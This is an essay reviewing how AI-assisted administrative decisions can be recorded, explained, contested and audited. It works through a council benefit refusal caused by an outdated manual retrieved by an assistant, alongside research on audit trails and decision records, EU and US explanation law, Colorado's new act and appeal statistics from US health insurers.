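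A partial record can also lead a reviewer to the wrong cause. Suppose the council had saved the claim form and the summary but not the retrieved passages. A reviewer would see correct facts in the form and an old rule in the summary, and might well blame the model.

### An audit trail for a language model

Unlike Cobbe and colleagues, Ojewale and colleagues prescribe how to build a reviewable system, in their case for language models. Their audit trail is a ledger that lists technical events and human decisions together in time order. Software adds an entry whenever somebody trains, deploys or reconfigures the model. People add approvals, waivers (permission to depart from a normal control) and attestations (formal statements, for example that a licence covers the data). Each human entry records the person responsible, the reason and the model or deployment it applies to.

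The ledger is built to reveal tampering. Each entry carries a hash, a short code that the software computes from the entry's contents and the previous entry's hash. If somebody edits the entry for 3 April, its hash no longer matches the one used to compute the next entry's hash, and a checking program reports the mismatch. The hashes cannot reveal an event that nobody logged. Somebody with control of the whole file could also recompute every hash to hide an edit, so Ojewale and colleagues suggest adding digital signatures or outside timestamps.

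Their mortgage scenario shows the ledger in use. A bank deploys an assistant, BankGPT, to answer customers' questions, while human loan officers keep the authority to lend. A committee approves an outside provider's base model and the old customer-service transcripts that the bank uses to train it further. Engineers then write prompt templates, choose settings for answer length and variety, connect the assistant to the product catalogue and add filters. They release it to some web and mobile users. Months later, a loan officer passes on the complaint about the unsuitable mortgage.

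The investigators pull every ledger entry for that assistant around the date of the complaint. The training and evaluation entries show what data the bank used and how the model performed before release. The deployment entries show which customers could use which version, and the configuration entries show the templates, settings and catalogue connection in force. Approvals and waivers show who authorised the release and any later exception. The bank still has to interview staff and analyse its logs to learn why this customer got unsuitable advice, because the ledger entries record the order of events but not their causes.

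Ojewale and colleagues would keep the configuration that "materially shapes behavior" but not "every low-level knob". In the benefit case, this could leave out the decisive item. To protect privacy, their design can store a hash and a redacted summary in place of each request and answer, with a pointer to fuller logs elsewhere. A hash can confirm that a saved prompt is genuine, but an auditor can't recover the March paragraph from it. The trail would show which version of the document store was live on 12 May, but that helps only if somebody kept that version.

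Solozobov (2026) points out that regulations specify what organisations must record but provide no data model for it, and that no single log format captures a whole decision. His Decision Event Schema is a template for combining material from the model, the rules applied, the connected systems and the governance records into one entry per decision.

### Ten questions about one decision

Brandes starts from what a reader needs to do with a record. A record is sufficient if it is true and if someone with only the record and the items it cites can explain, bound, re-derive and challenge the decision. Bounding a decision means saying what people may and may not rely on it for. The paper's worked examples are a dataset label, the release of an image and a change in a clinical-trial registry, so applying the scheme to a benefit claim extends it beyond those examples.

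A reader can re-derive a decision without re-running the model, by working out the result from the recorded rule and the recorded material. For the claimant, this means one subtraction and one comparison. If part of a decision cannot be repeated, the record only needs to include that fact and the reason for it. This standard is much easier to meet than one that requires a re-run to produce the same result, and the council could still meet it after the supplier withdrew the May model.

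Brandes decided what a record should contain by leaving out the answer to one question at a time and checking whether a reader could still put the record to all four uses. Without the decision-maker's name, for example, a reader could still check the arithmetic but could not object that the person had no authority. Ten questions are each needed for at least one use. The table applies them to the refusal of 12 May, with invented answers that a truthful record made that day might have contained.

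| Question | Answer for 12 May | Uses that fail without it |
|---|---|---|
| What was asserted, and by whom? | The claimant says she qualifies for housing benefit. | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| Why was that not already settled? | She has £11,500, but £2,500 of it is compensation, and the rules decide whether that counts. | Explain, bound |
| On what material was it decided? | Claim form, bank letter, the assistant's summary and the manual page it cited | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
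| Who or what decided? | The benefits officer. The assistant only summarised the file. | Explain, challenge |
| Under which rule, applied how? | Savings above £10,000 bar a claim. Compensation counts (manual, March edition). | Explain, re-derive, challenge |
| What status resulted, where and for how long? | Claim refused by this council from 12 May until a review or a new claim | All four |
| What does the status not establish? | That she hid any savings, or that she fails the test for other benefits | Bound |
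| What must stay true for it to hold? | Her savings and the rule on compensation stay as stated. | Bound, challenge |
| Can it be re-derived, and what cannot be? | Anyone can redo the sum. Nobody can repeat the officer's reading of the file. | Re-derive |
| On what grounds and where can it be challenged? | Wrong figures or wrong rule, first to the council's review team and then to a tribunal | Challenge |

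The answer about the rule reveals the error. The claimant or her adviser can see that the council applied a March edition in May, look up the current rule and arrive at £9,000.

None of the ten questions covers why the search returned the March edition. Brandes treats a model's output as one more piece of evidence, which somebody must then adopt under a stated rule. The council could therefore answer all ten questions and still have to search the document store for the cause. The removal test gives a reason to think each question is needed, but it does not prove that ten are enough. Brandes also ran no study with readers, so there is no evidence yet that readers given such a record do better than readers given an ordinary one.

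### What software can check

Brandes distinguishes the conformance, adequacy and fidelity of a record from one another and from the merits of the decision. Conformance is what software can check with general rules, such as whether the field for the applicable rule is filled in. Adequacy is whether the answers are specific enough to use, which a reader has to judge. For example, "the council's savings rules" would fill the field but would not tell the claimant anything useful. Checking fidelity requires evidence from outside the record, such as a log the officer did not write. A sufficient record must have adequacy and fidelity, but the decision need not be correct.

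To illustrate what software can detect, Brandes took three invented records and made 164 defective copies, each with a single fault. Brandes's existing record format has a built-in check for required sections, which caught all 51 copies that lacked one and missed the other 113. Of those, 60 had a blank answer, 23 lacked a field that their subject area requires, and 30 contradicted themselves, for instance by relying on evidence that the record did not list. Three additional checks caught all 113. Brandes says this result was guaranteed because one person wrote the format, the faults and the checks. The totals therefore don't measure how often real records fail.

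Individual records that passed when they should not have are better evidence. The built-in check accepted a record with all 19 of the fields that answer the ten questions left blank. The extra checks rejected that record, but all four checks passed the five sample records that come with the format, even though Brandes judged those samples too vague to use. All five had the same template instructions for objecting, though their subjects ranged from a labelling dispute to the admission of a piece of software. The clinical-trial sample applied a rule that depends on when enrolment began but listed no evidence of that date.

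Two further records show the limits of any general check. In one, Brandes rewrote a divided vote as a unanimous one, and the record passed all four checks, as any well-formed false record would. The other accurately describes a rule that the decider misapplied. It also passed, but a reader who applies the stated rule to the listed evidence gets a different answer and can find in the record where to send an objection.

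### A test on the EU's database

Brandes also applied these ten questions to the EU's public database of content restrictions, whose format someone else had designed. Its fields can fully answer four of the questions, which cover the material, who decided, the rule and the resulting restriction. They can partly answer two more, on what was asserted and, through a yes-or-no field on whether the content is illegal, what the restriction does not establish. The format has no field for the other four, which are why the matter was unsettled, what the restriction depends on, whether anyone can re-derive it and how to challenge it.

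The count depends on judgement. Brandes was the only grader and had seen the format before writing the questions. Brandes later raised three grades, two of them because the original grade had been stricter than the standard applied to Brandes's own format. Without those changes, the count would have been two, three and five. The changes did not affect the finding that the four questions with no field went unanswered.

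The 25 real statements, one per platform, show how people fill in the fields that do exist. The format has a field for why the content fell under the rule, and Brandes had predicted in writing that most statements would answer this in full. In 18 of the 25, no free text did. Under a stricter reading that Brandes adopted partway through the coding, the figure was 24. The best answer came from a platform that removed a browser extension for requesting two named permissions that the extension did not use. Another platform filled the compulsory field for the facts with "VIDE", French for "empty". A third stated that it did not know the content's date and had entered the decision date so that the upload would go through.

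The sample of 25 statements cannot be used to estimate a rate, because the database listed more than 4.7 billion in November 2026, 23 of the 25 came from a single day, and a small news site counted for as much as Reddit. The sample does support Brandes's remark that "requiring a field produces an entry, not an answer", since one compulsory field containing the word "empty" is enough to prove it.

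### Reports that are visible but not reconstructable

Hon Bor So makes a similar claim on a much larger scale, arguing that mandatory reporting produces records that anyone can inspect but nobody can use to independently work out how the outcome came about. The evidence comes from the Boundary Transparency Index, which scores a record from 0 to 12 across six fields. A working paper applies the index to 2,500 Californian reports of "disengagements" (when a self-driving car's system or its test driver ends automated driving), 1,473 reports under a US federal order on automated vehicles, and 25,000 consumer complaints about financial companies.

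Waymo's reports scored an average of 3.86 under California's disengagement rules and 9.61 under the federal order. Because the company is the same in both cases, So attributes the difference to the reporting framework. Scores in California did not improve significantly over time.

But the two frameworks cover different events. The federal order concerns crashes, according to IIHS, the American insurers' road-safety institute, whereas a disengagement need not involve a collision. A company has more to write down after a crash, so part of the gap may come from the event rather than the form. *Autonomous Vehicle Reporting Data Is Driving AV Innovation Right Off the Road*, an article from the law firm Fenwick, calls the usefulness of disengagement data much more questionable than that of collision data. A fairer test would compare reports of the same crash, which is possible because California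 has its own collision form.

The scores also cannot show why the reports are thin. The working papers call the pattern "compliance minimisation", which suggests that companies leave out whatever they can, but the papers also attribute it to the structure of the forms. Adding fields would fix a badly designed form but would do little if the company is reluctant to disclose. A thin public report doesn't show what the company keeps in its own logs, which a regulator might be able to demand.

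The index needs more testing. In *Measuring Decision-Record Reconstructability in Intelligent Systems*, So had two blinded raters, plus a supplementary third, score 60 of the Californian reports. An earlier paper by So gives the agreement between raters as 0.837, where 1 is perfect. High agreement shows that raters apply the scheme alike, but not that a high score means a decision can be reconstructed. Researchers would have to test that by giving readers the records of decisions whose course is already known and seeing how much they recover. The scheme has also existed in several versions, which So wrote a technical note to reconcile.

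The validation study also covers 46 British public-sector transparency records. The *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies* asks for one record per tool, but it requires them only of central government and encourages other bodies to follow. The council may therefore have no record for its assistant, and any record it had would describe the tool in general, not what happened on 12 May. A related pilot on ten of these records had to add a rule to distinguish a class of events from a single event, and So describes the pilot's scoring scheme as "not a validated instrument". Together, these studies suggest that a duty to report does not by itself produce records outsiders can use, but the size of the problem remains unknown.

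### Who decides what is proportionate

The main weakness of reviewability is that the organisation under review chooses the evidence. Cobbe and colleagues leave it to those responsible for a process to identify the likely forums and decide which records would be proportionate. Before the assistant went live, the council might have decided in good faith not to save the retrieved passages, because anyone could look them up in the manual. That reason would have seemed sensible until 9 June, but a council that wanted to make complaints harder could also have given it.

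An honest forecast of the likely review can also be wrong. A council that expects appeals to a tribunal will keep the claim form, the bank letter and its own decision letter, but not a record of which passages the assistant retrieved, because no appeal would require one. An auditor will then be unable to use those files to find every claim that the March edition affected.

People in some organisations also manipulate records. Brandes cites Chappidi and colleagues' survey of 100 practitioners about record-keeping for accountability. Most respondents who had seen such record-keeping change their organisation thought the change was positive. But some described colleagues who classified events favourably or falsified records, and in one account staff altered records in bulk before an audit and changed them back afterwards.

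Fixed questions remove some of this discretion. If a regulator required answers to Brandes's ten, the council could no longer omit the rule it applied or the material it used on the grounds that such detail was disproportionate. A list also lets readers see which questions went unanswered, which they cannot do with a log that was never designed to answer them. Fixed questions are compatible with reviewability, because Cobbe and colleagues expect oversight bodies to help define it in practice and call for guidance on record formats.

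Ojewale and colleagues designed their trail with the EU AI Act's logging duty for high-risk systems in mind, but ComplexDiscovery reports that the EU has postponed that duty to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others.

Even then, somebody has to judge whether the answers are good enough. "The council's guidance manual" answers the question about material and would pass every mechanical check, but the claimant needs to know that the March edition was used. The platforms that reported to the EU filled in fixed fields and had a regulator, yet one still wrote "VIDE". Fixed questions are likely to work only if someone outside the organisation reads at least a sample of the answers and sends back the uninformative ones.

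## The view that the affected person needs reasons to dispute

The person whose claim the council refused has the most reason to reject an uninformative answer. On the third view, an audit standard should be judged by whether it lets her object on a specific ground. If she writes only that the refusal is unfair, the reviewer has nothing to investigate, but anyone with the current manual can check a complaint that the council applied a rule that ended on 31 March. To make a specific objection like this, she needs the council's reasons but not its logs.

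### Explanation and justification

The council might give her an explanation of its decision or a justification for it. *Arguing with AI* (Diakopoulos, 2026) takes this distinction from Henin and Le Métayer (2022). An explanation helps someone understand a decision and the facts behind it, whereas a justification gives reasons why the decision is acceptable. In Diakopoulos's example, a bank refuses a loan. The explanation is that the applicant's debts are too large a share of her income. The justification is that lending above that share would break the bank's responsible-lending policy, which protects borrowers from debts they cannot afford. The applicant can dispute the explanation by showing that the bank has her debts wrong, or the justification by arguing that a norm of fair lending outweighs the bank's policy.

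A full explanation of the refusal of 12 May would describe how a search returned a March page, the model repeated it and the officer copied the result into a letter. An internal investigator needs all of that, but the claimant needs only the justification, because it contains the mistake. The justification was that savings above £10,000 bar a claim and that compensation counts as savings.

Some recent papers rank justification above transparency. *All you need is…. justification* (Muralidharan and Savulescu, 2026) defines algorithmic justifiability as an algorithm's ability to help people understand why its decision is correct. It argues that justifiability serves procedural fairness at least as well as transparency does, and is better at helping people avoid bad outcomes. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) holds that automated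 decisions are acceptable only if the people who receive them consider them justified. The position paper *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects* (Kolarova and Schmude, 2025) adds that justifications influence whether people accept or contest a decision.

But a justification can be sound and still leave out why something happened. Suppose the council used software to pick out claims from certain streets for closer checks. The savings rule might justify every refusal that followed, but no claimant could tell from her letter that her address had led to the check. She would need an explanation to object to that treatment. Somebody can also write a justification months after the decision, which the American rule against new reasons guards against. The third view is therefore more convincing for objections to a result than for objections to how the council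 selected or handled a case.

### From a refusal to a settled dispute

Diakopoulos sets out six steps in an idealised version of contestation, the process of challenging a decision. The table applies these steps to the benefit case and adds a way each could fail.

| Step | In the benefit case | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Harm discovery** | The claimant gets the letter refusing her benefit. | The letter looks correct, so she accepts it. |
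| **System explanation** | She asks how the council reached the decision. | Nobody at the council can tell her. |
| **Challenge consideration** | She compares the letter with the current rules. | The letter names no rule. |
| **Challenge argument** | On 9 June she objects that the rule has ended. | She cannot find out where to write. |
| **AI system argument** | The council defends counting her compensation. | It replaces its original reason with a new one. |
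| **Resolution** | The council's review team or a tribunal decides. | The reviewer has no power to change the decision. |

Diakopoulos describes the dispute as an argument between a person and an AI system, and in his fifth step the system may justify its own output. This description fits the benefit case poorly, because the assistant only summarised the file and the council must defend the refusal. He agrees that AI systems should not referee such disputes.

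The steps also assume that the person can make the operator answer. Pi and colleagues, cited by Diakopoulos, studied dozens of real disputes and found that operators may deny responsibility, play down the harm, withhold information, restrict complaint channels, blame their own staff or delay. Groups have better prospects because they can pool money and information. A tenants' charity that collected ten refusal letters might notice that the operator had counted compensation as savings in every case, a pattern that no single claimant could see.

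### The ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) provides some of that power. The leading ruling on what an organisation must explain is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which the Court of Justice of the European Union decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. Austria's data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic involved. The firm went to court, arguing that trade secrecy excused it from telling her any more.

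On 23 October 2019 an Austrian court ruled against the firm, finding that it had broken the GDPR because its only explanation was a score and a statement that it gave certain social and demographic data equal weight. The firm provided nothing further, yet the City of Vienna refused to enforce the order. What the firm had told CK also seemed to be untrue. The score it disclosed showed very good credit, but the assessment that the phone company relied on had led to a refusal.

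CK sued again, and the Vienna court asked an expert what the firm should disclose. The expert listed her personal data, the mathematical formula, the value she received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. So that she could check the firm's disclosure, the expert added a list of scores from the same calculation over the six months before and after hers.

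The Court of Justice of the European Union chose a different standard. The firm must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to CK's data, concisely and intelligibly, so that she can understand which of her data it used and how they led to the result. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively use their GDPR right to contest fully automated decisions without understanding the reasons for them. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough to meet this duty. The complexity of the calculation does not excuse the firm from explaining it. If the assessment behind the refusal differed from the one CK received, the firm must explain the difference too.

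A firm that believes an explanation would expose trade secrets or other people's data must give the protected material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. The judgment rules out an Austrian provision that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. CK therefore gets a short explanation, while a reviewer can examine the calculation behind it. Somebody has to keep that calculation so that a reviewer can check whether the explanation is true.

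A later ruling limits the right of access. Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access* reports that since 19 March 2026 an organisation may refuse an access request made solely to seek compensation for a breach of the GDPR. A person who requests access to contest an adverse decision has a different purpose.

### A letter she can argue with

The Court suggested that, for profiling like CK's, it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in her data would have changed the result. This is called a counterfactual, and its usefulness depends on which change the writer picks. The council could truthfully tell the claimant that she would have qualified with £1,500 less in savings, and she might then spend the money and apply again. If it truthfully told her instead that she would have qualified without her compensation being counted, she would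 have reason to ask why the council counted it. A policy letter from SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, lists this kind of choice among the gaps in current law. Explanation techniques can produce several plausible accounts of one decision, and the rules do not prevent a firm from picking the one that suits it.

The council could have sent this letter:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit. We used an automated tool to help us assess it. We based our decision on our internal policy and the financial information in your claim.

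Every sentence of it may be true, but it leaves the claimant with nothing to check. It could instead have sent this one:

> We refused your claim because we counted £11,500 in savings and our limit is £10,000. The total includes £2,500 that your bank's letter describes as compensation for an injury. We counted it under the compensation rule in our manual (March edition). Without it, you would have had £9,000 and would have qualified. An AI assistant summarised your file and a benefits officer made the decision. You can dispute the figures or the rule by writing to our review team by 12 June.

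This letter gives the rule, the fact the council relied on and what would have changed the result, without mentioning prompts, sampling settings or model versions. If an officer had had to write it, he might well have noticed the word "March" before posting it.

The real letter of 12 May was more useful to the claimant than the vague one. The officer copied the assistant's paragraph, which cited the old rule, so she could spot the mistake. If he had written the refusal in his own words, she might never have found it.

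### When a person decides with a machine's help

The GDPR's strongest rights apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, but an officer decided the claim on 12 May. If a human signature were enough to avoid such a rule, most assisted decisions would fall outside it. The Court of Justice narrowed this gap on 7 December 2023 in a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates credit scores. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026) explains that, under the ruling, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions can apply to an outside agency's score if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Without the ruling, a loan applicant might get an explanation from neither the bank, which did not know how the score arose, nor the agency, which claimed to have decided nothing.

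It is unclear how far the ruling applies beyond scores. SCHUFA supplied a probability about a person, while the council's assistant supplied a summary that contained a rule. The officer relied strongly on that summary, but a court would have to extend the ruling's reasoning from numbers to text. The claimant would also have to prove that the officer relied on the summary. Figures on how often officers changed the assistant's wording would be better evidence of this than one officer's memory of a single case in May.

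Other laws set different thresholds for automated involvement. Under the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive, automated processing need only be "involved" in a credit assessment, as Górski notes. The directive's provisions have applied since 20 November 2026, according to *The Hollow Explanation* (SmarterArticles, 2026). Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers decisions that an automated output "materially influences". The table compares these laws with others as they stood in December 2026.

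| Law | Which decisions it covers | What the person can learn | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GDPR, Articles 15 and 22** | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | That automated decision-making took place, the logic involved and the likely consequences. Article 22 adds rights to human intervention and to contest many of these decisions. | May 2018 |
| **Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8)** | Credit assessments that involve automated processing of personal data | A clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and its effect on the decision | 20 November 2026 |
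| **AI Act, Article 86** | Decisions with significant adverse effects that rely on the output of most kinds of listed high-risk system | On request, the role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | Unclear: the Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but its main duties for these systems start in December 2027 |
| **Digital Services Act, Article 17** | Restrictions that online platforms and other hosts place on content or accounts | The restriction, the facts, any use of automated means, the legal or contractual ground, and the routes of redress | February 2024 (2023 for the largest platforms) |
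| **UK GDPR, as amended by the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025** | Significant decisions with no meaningful human involvement | Information about the decision, with rights to respond, to get human intervention and to contest it | February 2026 |
| **US adverse-action notices** | Refusals of credit, and adverse decisions based on a consumer report | For credit, the specific reasons or the right to ask for them. For reports, the agency that supplied the report and the right to dispute it. | 1970s |
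| **Colorado, Senate Bill 26-189** | Adverse decisions in listed fields that an automated output materially influences | Within 30 days, the decision, the system's role, how to ask about the system and data, and the rights to correction and human review | Decisions from 1 January 2027 |

Under American credit law and the Digital Services Act, the outcome triggers the duty to give reasons. A lender that refuses credit, for example, must give them whether a model, a clerk or both made the decision, so the applicant does not have to prove how much the machine contributed. Under the GDPR and the British rules, a claimant may have to establish the machine's contribution before she is entitled to an explanation.

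In the UK, her case would depend on whether the officer's involvement was meaningful. It probably was not if he pasted in a paragraph without opening the file, but the council's records may not show whether he opened it. The old Article 22 allowed solely automated decisions in only three situations, while the 2025 Act generally allows them as long as the organisation provides safeguards. An article on Oxford Law Blogs (2026) says the Act "removes a critical protection" just as automated credit decisions are becoming more complex, and contrasts it with the EU's directive.

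Article 86 of the AI Act seems better suited to assisted decisions because it covers decisions a deployer takes "on the basis of" a system's output. But it does not apply where other EU law already provides the right to an explanation, so Górski concludes that it does not govern credit scoring. European laws also don't settle what a good explanation looks like in practice. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that texts such as the GDPR and the Digital Services Act give no guidance on turning their provisions into requirements for a system.

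### Colorado's attempt

Colorado has gone further than most in regulating AI-assisted decisions. Under Senate Bill 26-189, enacted in May 2026, a system's output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. The covered fields include employment, housing, lending and public benefits. A person who receives an adverse decision can ask for review by someone who has the authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence and does not default to the system's output. The organisation has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

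The benefits assistant would probably still fall outside the act. The act excludes tools used solely to summarise or present information for human review, and the council had instructed its assistant not to recommend an outcome. This exclusion makes sense if a summary leaves the decision to its reader, but on 12 May the summary effectively settled the claim by supplying the wrong rule.

The details depend on rules that the state's attorney general must adopt by 1 January 2027. The first formal draft, Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out on 11 August. It would require a notice to give the specific principal reasons for an adverse outcome, and referring only to internal standards or policies would not be enough. If a score was a principal reason, the person would have to receive the score.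 If one fact led to automatic refusal, the notice would have to name it. An organisation that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons would be in breach, so the draft would indirectly require organisations to keep records good enough to identify those reasons.

The draft's sample notices vary in how much they give a person to dispute. In one, an organisation refuses to help an applicant with the costs of buying a home because her income exceeds the programme's limit of $75,000. She can check both figures. In another, a college awards a student half of his tuition, citing his income, bank statements and school grades. He learns which data the college considered, but not what was wrong with them.

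Contestability's *Making review rights usable* summarises Kerry Thornhill's comment on the revised interim draft that the department issued on 6 October. Thornhill objects to notices that name only a category of data. A job applicant who learns that an employer considered "employment information" does not know what to investigate. If she learns from the notice that the employer recorded four months of relevant experience and required twelve, she can question the record, the requirement or how the employer applied it. Thornhill also asks for records, made at the time, of what the human decision-maker actually considered.

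In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the start of the duties. The department had promised only to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" at first, and that promise does not bind it. Crenshaw also wants the department to narrow the draft's presumption about when an output counts as a material influence. EPIC, an American privacy group, joined two other organisations in asking for stronger rules, and one of its lawyers testified at the public hearing. The Colorado Attorney General had scheduled the hearing for 26 October (*Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*). Zweifel-Keegan (2026), in *A view from DC*, notes that California's regulations on automated decisions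 also take effect on 1 January. They apply only to businesses that the state's privacy law covers.

Enforcement may be the weak point of the disclosure duties in Senate Bill 26-189. Only the attorney general can enforce them, and until 2030 an organisation will usually get 60 days to fix a violation before any action. Someone who receives a useless notice can complain but cannot sue under the act. An organisation may also withhold a trade secret if it tells the person it has done so. Unlike *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the act does not require the organisation to submit the secret to a court or regulator for a decision.

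### The charge of "regulatory fiction"

Górski argues that rights to an explanation can become a "regulatory fiction", in which organisations comply formally but the person gains nothing. He criticises technical explanations, which commonly estimate how much each input contributed to a model's output. He says developers looking for bugs and biases are their main users. The estimates may also misdescribe the model. In research he cites, lawyers were unsure how to interpret texts in which software had highlighted the passages that most affected its classification. Tax lawyers also found such explanations very different from the material they normally work with. A customer with no training in law or statistics is unlikely to understand them better.

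Another difficulty is that average weights may not show what decided an individual case. A model may give income half the weight across all applicants, while one applicant's credit history decided her case. According to Górski, courts in Amsterdam and Austria have accepted that a company need disclose only its general weights. That would leave this applicant arguing about her income instead of her credit history.

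Górski draws a comparison with judges, who are expected to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them, but not to describe what happened in their brain or mind. A Polish court that relies on an expert must still give its own reasons, and Górski would hold a bank that buys a credit score to the same standard. He wants courts to read the existing right to an explanation broadly enough to include this kind of legal justification.

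His critique therefore targets a narrow reading of the right. The national rulings he cites predate *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, which moved the law somewhat closer to his position. In that case, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that disclosing the formula alone was not enough and required the firm to explain what it actually did with CK's data. The court did not require the firm to show that its decision was right, so a customer could receive a clear and lawful explanation of a bad lending policy.

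CK's case supports a different version of this criticism. The Austrian court order in her favour became final, but more than five years after the order, the courts were still deciding what she was entitled to read about a €10 phone contract. A better definition of "explanation" might have shortened the dispute, but she also needed an authority willing to enforce the order.

There is also little evidence yet that justifications would work better. Górski reports no test in which consumers who received one challenged a decision more successfully. He suggests that language models could write justifications, but acknowledges that these models can present false information as fact, so he is working on adding logical rules as a check. In the benefit case, an assistant with the March manual still in its document store could write a fluent defence of the refusal, with a rule, a figure and a counterfactual.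 This would give the claimant a specific ground for challenging the refusal, provided that she or her adviser looked up the current rule.

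## The view that the case should be decided afresh

On the fourth view, the council can decide the claim afresh without finding out why the assistant cited the old rule. A second officer can use the claim form, the bank letter and the current manual to award the benefit the same morning. The claimant wants a correct decision, and investigating the document store would only delay it.

The second officer needs no record of the first decision, so he can still decide the case afresh after the supplier has withdrawn the May model. He has to understand housing benefit but not retrieval, and any council that pays the benefit can provide an officer with that knowledge.

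Correcting one claim does not help other people affected by the same fault. On this view, the remedy is to audit the system across many cases, which can reveal a pattern of wrong refusals even if nobody knows what caused any one of them.

### The case against reconstruction

Juneja and Sane (2026), in *Supervising what you cannot inspect*, make a similar argument about banks. A traditional lender's scorecard was a short list of weighted factors that stayed the same for long periods, so a supervisor could read it and ask why each factor was there. Banks now rent AI models that change continuously and behave probabilistically, and even the banks cannot fully inspect them. Juneja and Sane conclude that rules demanding replicability will either fail or stifle the technology. They expect that if regulators respond by asking for more documentation and validation, banks will choose models that are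 easy to document over models that suit them better, or delay using AI.

They name no bank that has done this, so it remains a prediction. An easily documented model may also be the right choice where customers need to dispute the outcome. They believe a supervisor should be able to observe a system's outcomes, attribute them to causes and have people reverse them. To make attribution possible, they want banks to log which version of the system made each decision, what information it received and whether a person overruled it. Their objection is therefore limited to replicating and inspecting models. The log would contain much of what a reviewer needs to reconstruct the refusal of 12 May.

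Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, objects to explanations on political grounds. She argues that technical transparency mostly empowers experts from private AI companies, because the public cannot follow the material and comes to depend on unaccountable intermediaries. Counterfactuals are easier to follow, but she thinks they make people dependent on the state. In her example, a child-protection algorithm rates a child as being at high risk, and the parents learn what they must change to keep the child, such as giving up alcohol or moving house. They cannot question whether the changes really matter, yet they have little choice but to try to make them because they could lose the child. When an official decides in person, the parents can at least argue their case, and Pamuk counts the loss of that contact among the harms of automation.

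Pamuk instead proposes publicly justifying the whole system, by standards settled through politics, so that citizens can hold someone responsible for how it distributes benefits and burdens. This would not by itself return a child to one family. A fresh decision could, but the parents would then depend on the second official's judgement instead of the algorithm's. Pamuk's objection has less force in the benefit case, since the claimant can compare her savings with a £10,000 limit without an expert. It applies best to scores that a layperson cannot check, and decisions based on those scores are often the hardest to make afresh.

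### Looking for errors across many cases

An auditor can find some faults without reading any prompts. Juneja and Sane recommend paired testing, which means submitting two applications that differ in only one detail. The council could create two test claims, each with savings of £11,500, and include a bank letter that describes £2,500 of the savings as compensation in only one of them. Since 1 April, officers should refuse the claim that doesn't mention compensation and approve the other. If they refuse both, the council has found the error.

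Other faults are invisible to the people they harm, so appeals won't reveal them. Juneja and Sane describe a bank whose model decides which overdue borrowers get a phone call from an employee and which get automated messages. The overall repayment rate rises, but one group receives fewer calls and does much worse. A borrower in that group has no refusal letter to dispute and doesn't know that the bank considered calling her. The bank can see the gap if it records the model version, action, customer group and outcome for each account. It can also keep a small share of accounts on the old method for comparison.

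Totals alone are less useful. Suppose the council has handled 2,000 claims since 1 April, 20 of them from people whose injury compensation takes them over the limit. Wrongly refusing all 20 adds one percentage point to the refusal rate, which an auditor could easily put down to ordinary variation. Sorting the refusals by type of savings would make all 20 stand out, but the auditor needs a record of each case to do that. Someone also has to think of checking compensation. Juneja and Sane propose that supervisors collect test cases from incidents and complaints, so the claimant's letter of 9 June could suggest the paired test.

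### What happens when people appeal

Fresh decisions mainly help those who ask for them. Some of the best figures on how many people ask come from Medicare Advantage, the private plans through which many older and disabled Americans get their public health insurance. These plans often require prior authorisation, meaning that the insurer must approve a treatment in advance. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the American health-policy research group KFF, reports 4.1 million full or partial refusals in 2024, or 7.7% of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 11.5% of these refusals, and insurers at least partly reversed 80.7% of the ones appealed. That is about 470,000 appeals and 380,000 reversals, with 3.6 million refusals that nobody appealed.

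The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) looked at one service in more detail. *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) covers requests to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after illness, injury or surgery. The insurers refused 12% of requests, and 95% of the appeals succeeded. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) gives figures for 2025 and also covers Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes, and the Affordable Care Act marketplace for individual policies.

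| Refusals | Share appealed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| **Medicare Advantage, all services, 2024** (KFF) | 11.5% | 80.7% |
| **Medicare Advantage, skilled nursing admissions, June 2024** (HHS OIG) | 18% | 95% |
| **Medicare Advantage, largest insurers, 2025** (KFF) | Not required | 67% |
| **Medicaid managed care, largest insurers, 2025** (KFF) | Not required | 47% |
| **Affordable Care Act marketplace, largest insurers, 2025** (KFF) | Not required | 43% |

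The 2025 figures cover only large insurers and non-urgent requests, so the difference between 80.7% and 67% is no evidence that appeals have become harder to win.

Nobody can read the share of wrong refusals off this table, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Call the share of refusals that people appeal *a* and the share of appeals they win *w*. If every refusal that went unchallenged was right, the share of wrong refusals is *a* × *w*. If every one of them was wrong, it is *a* × *w* + (1 − *a*). For skilled nursing admissions:

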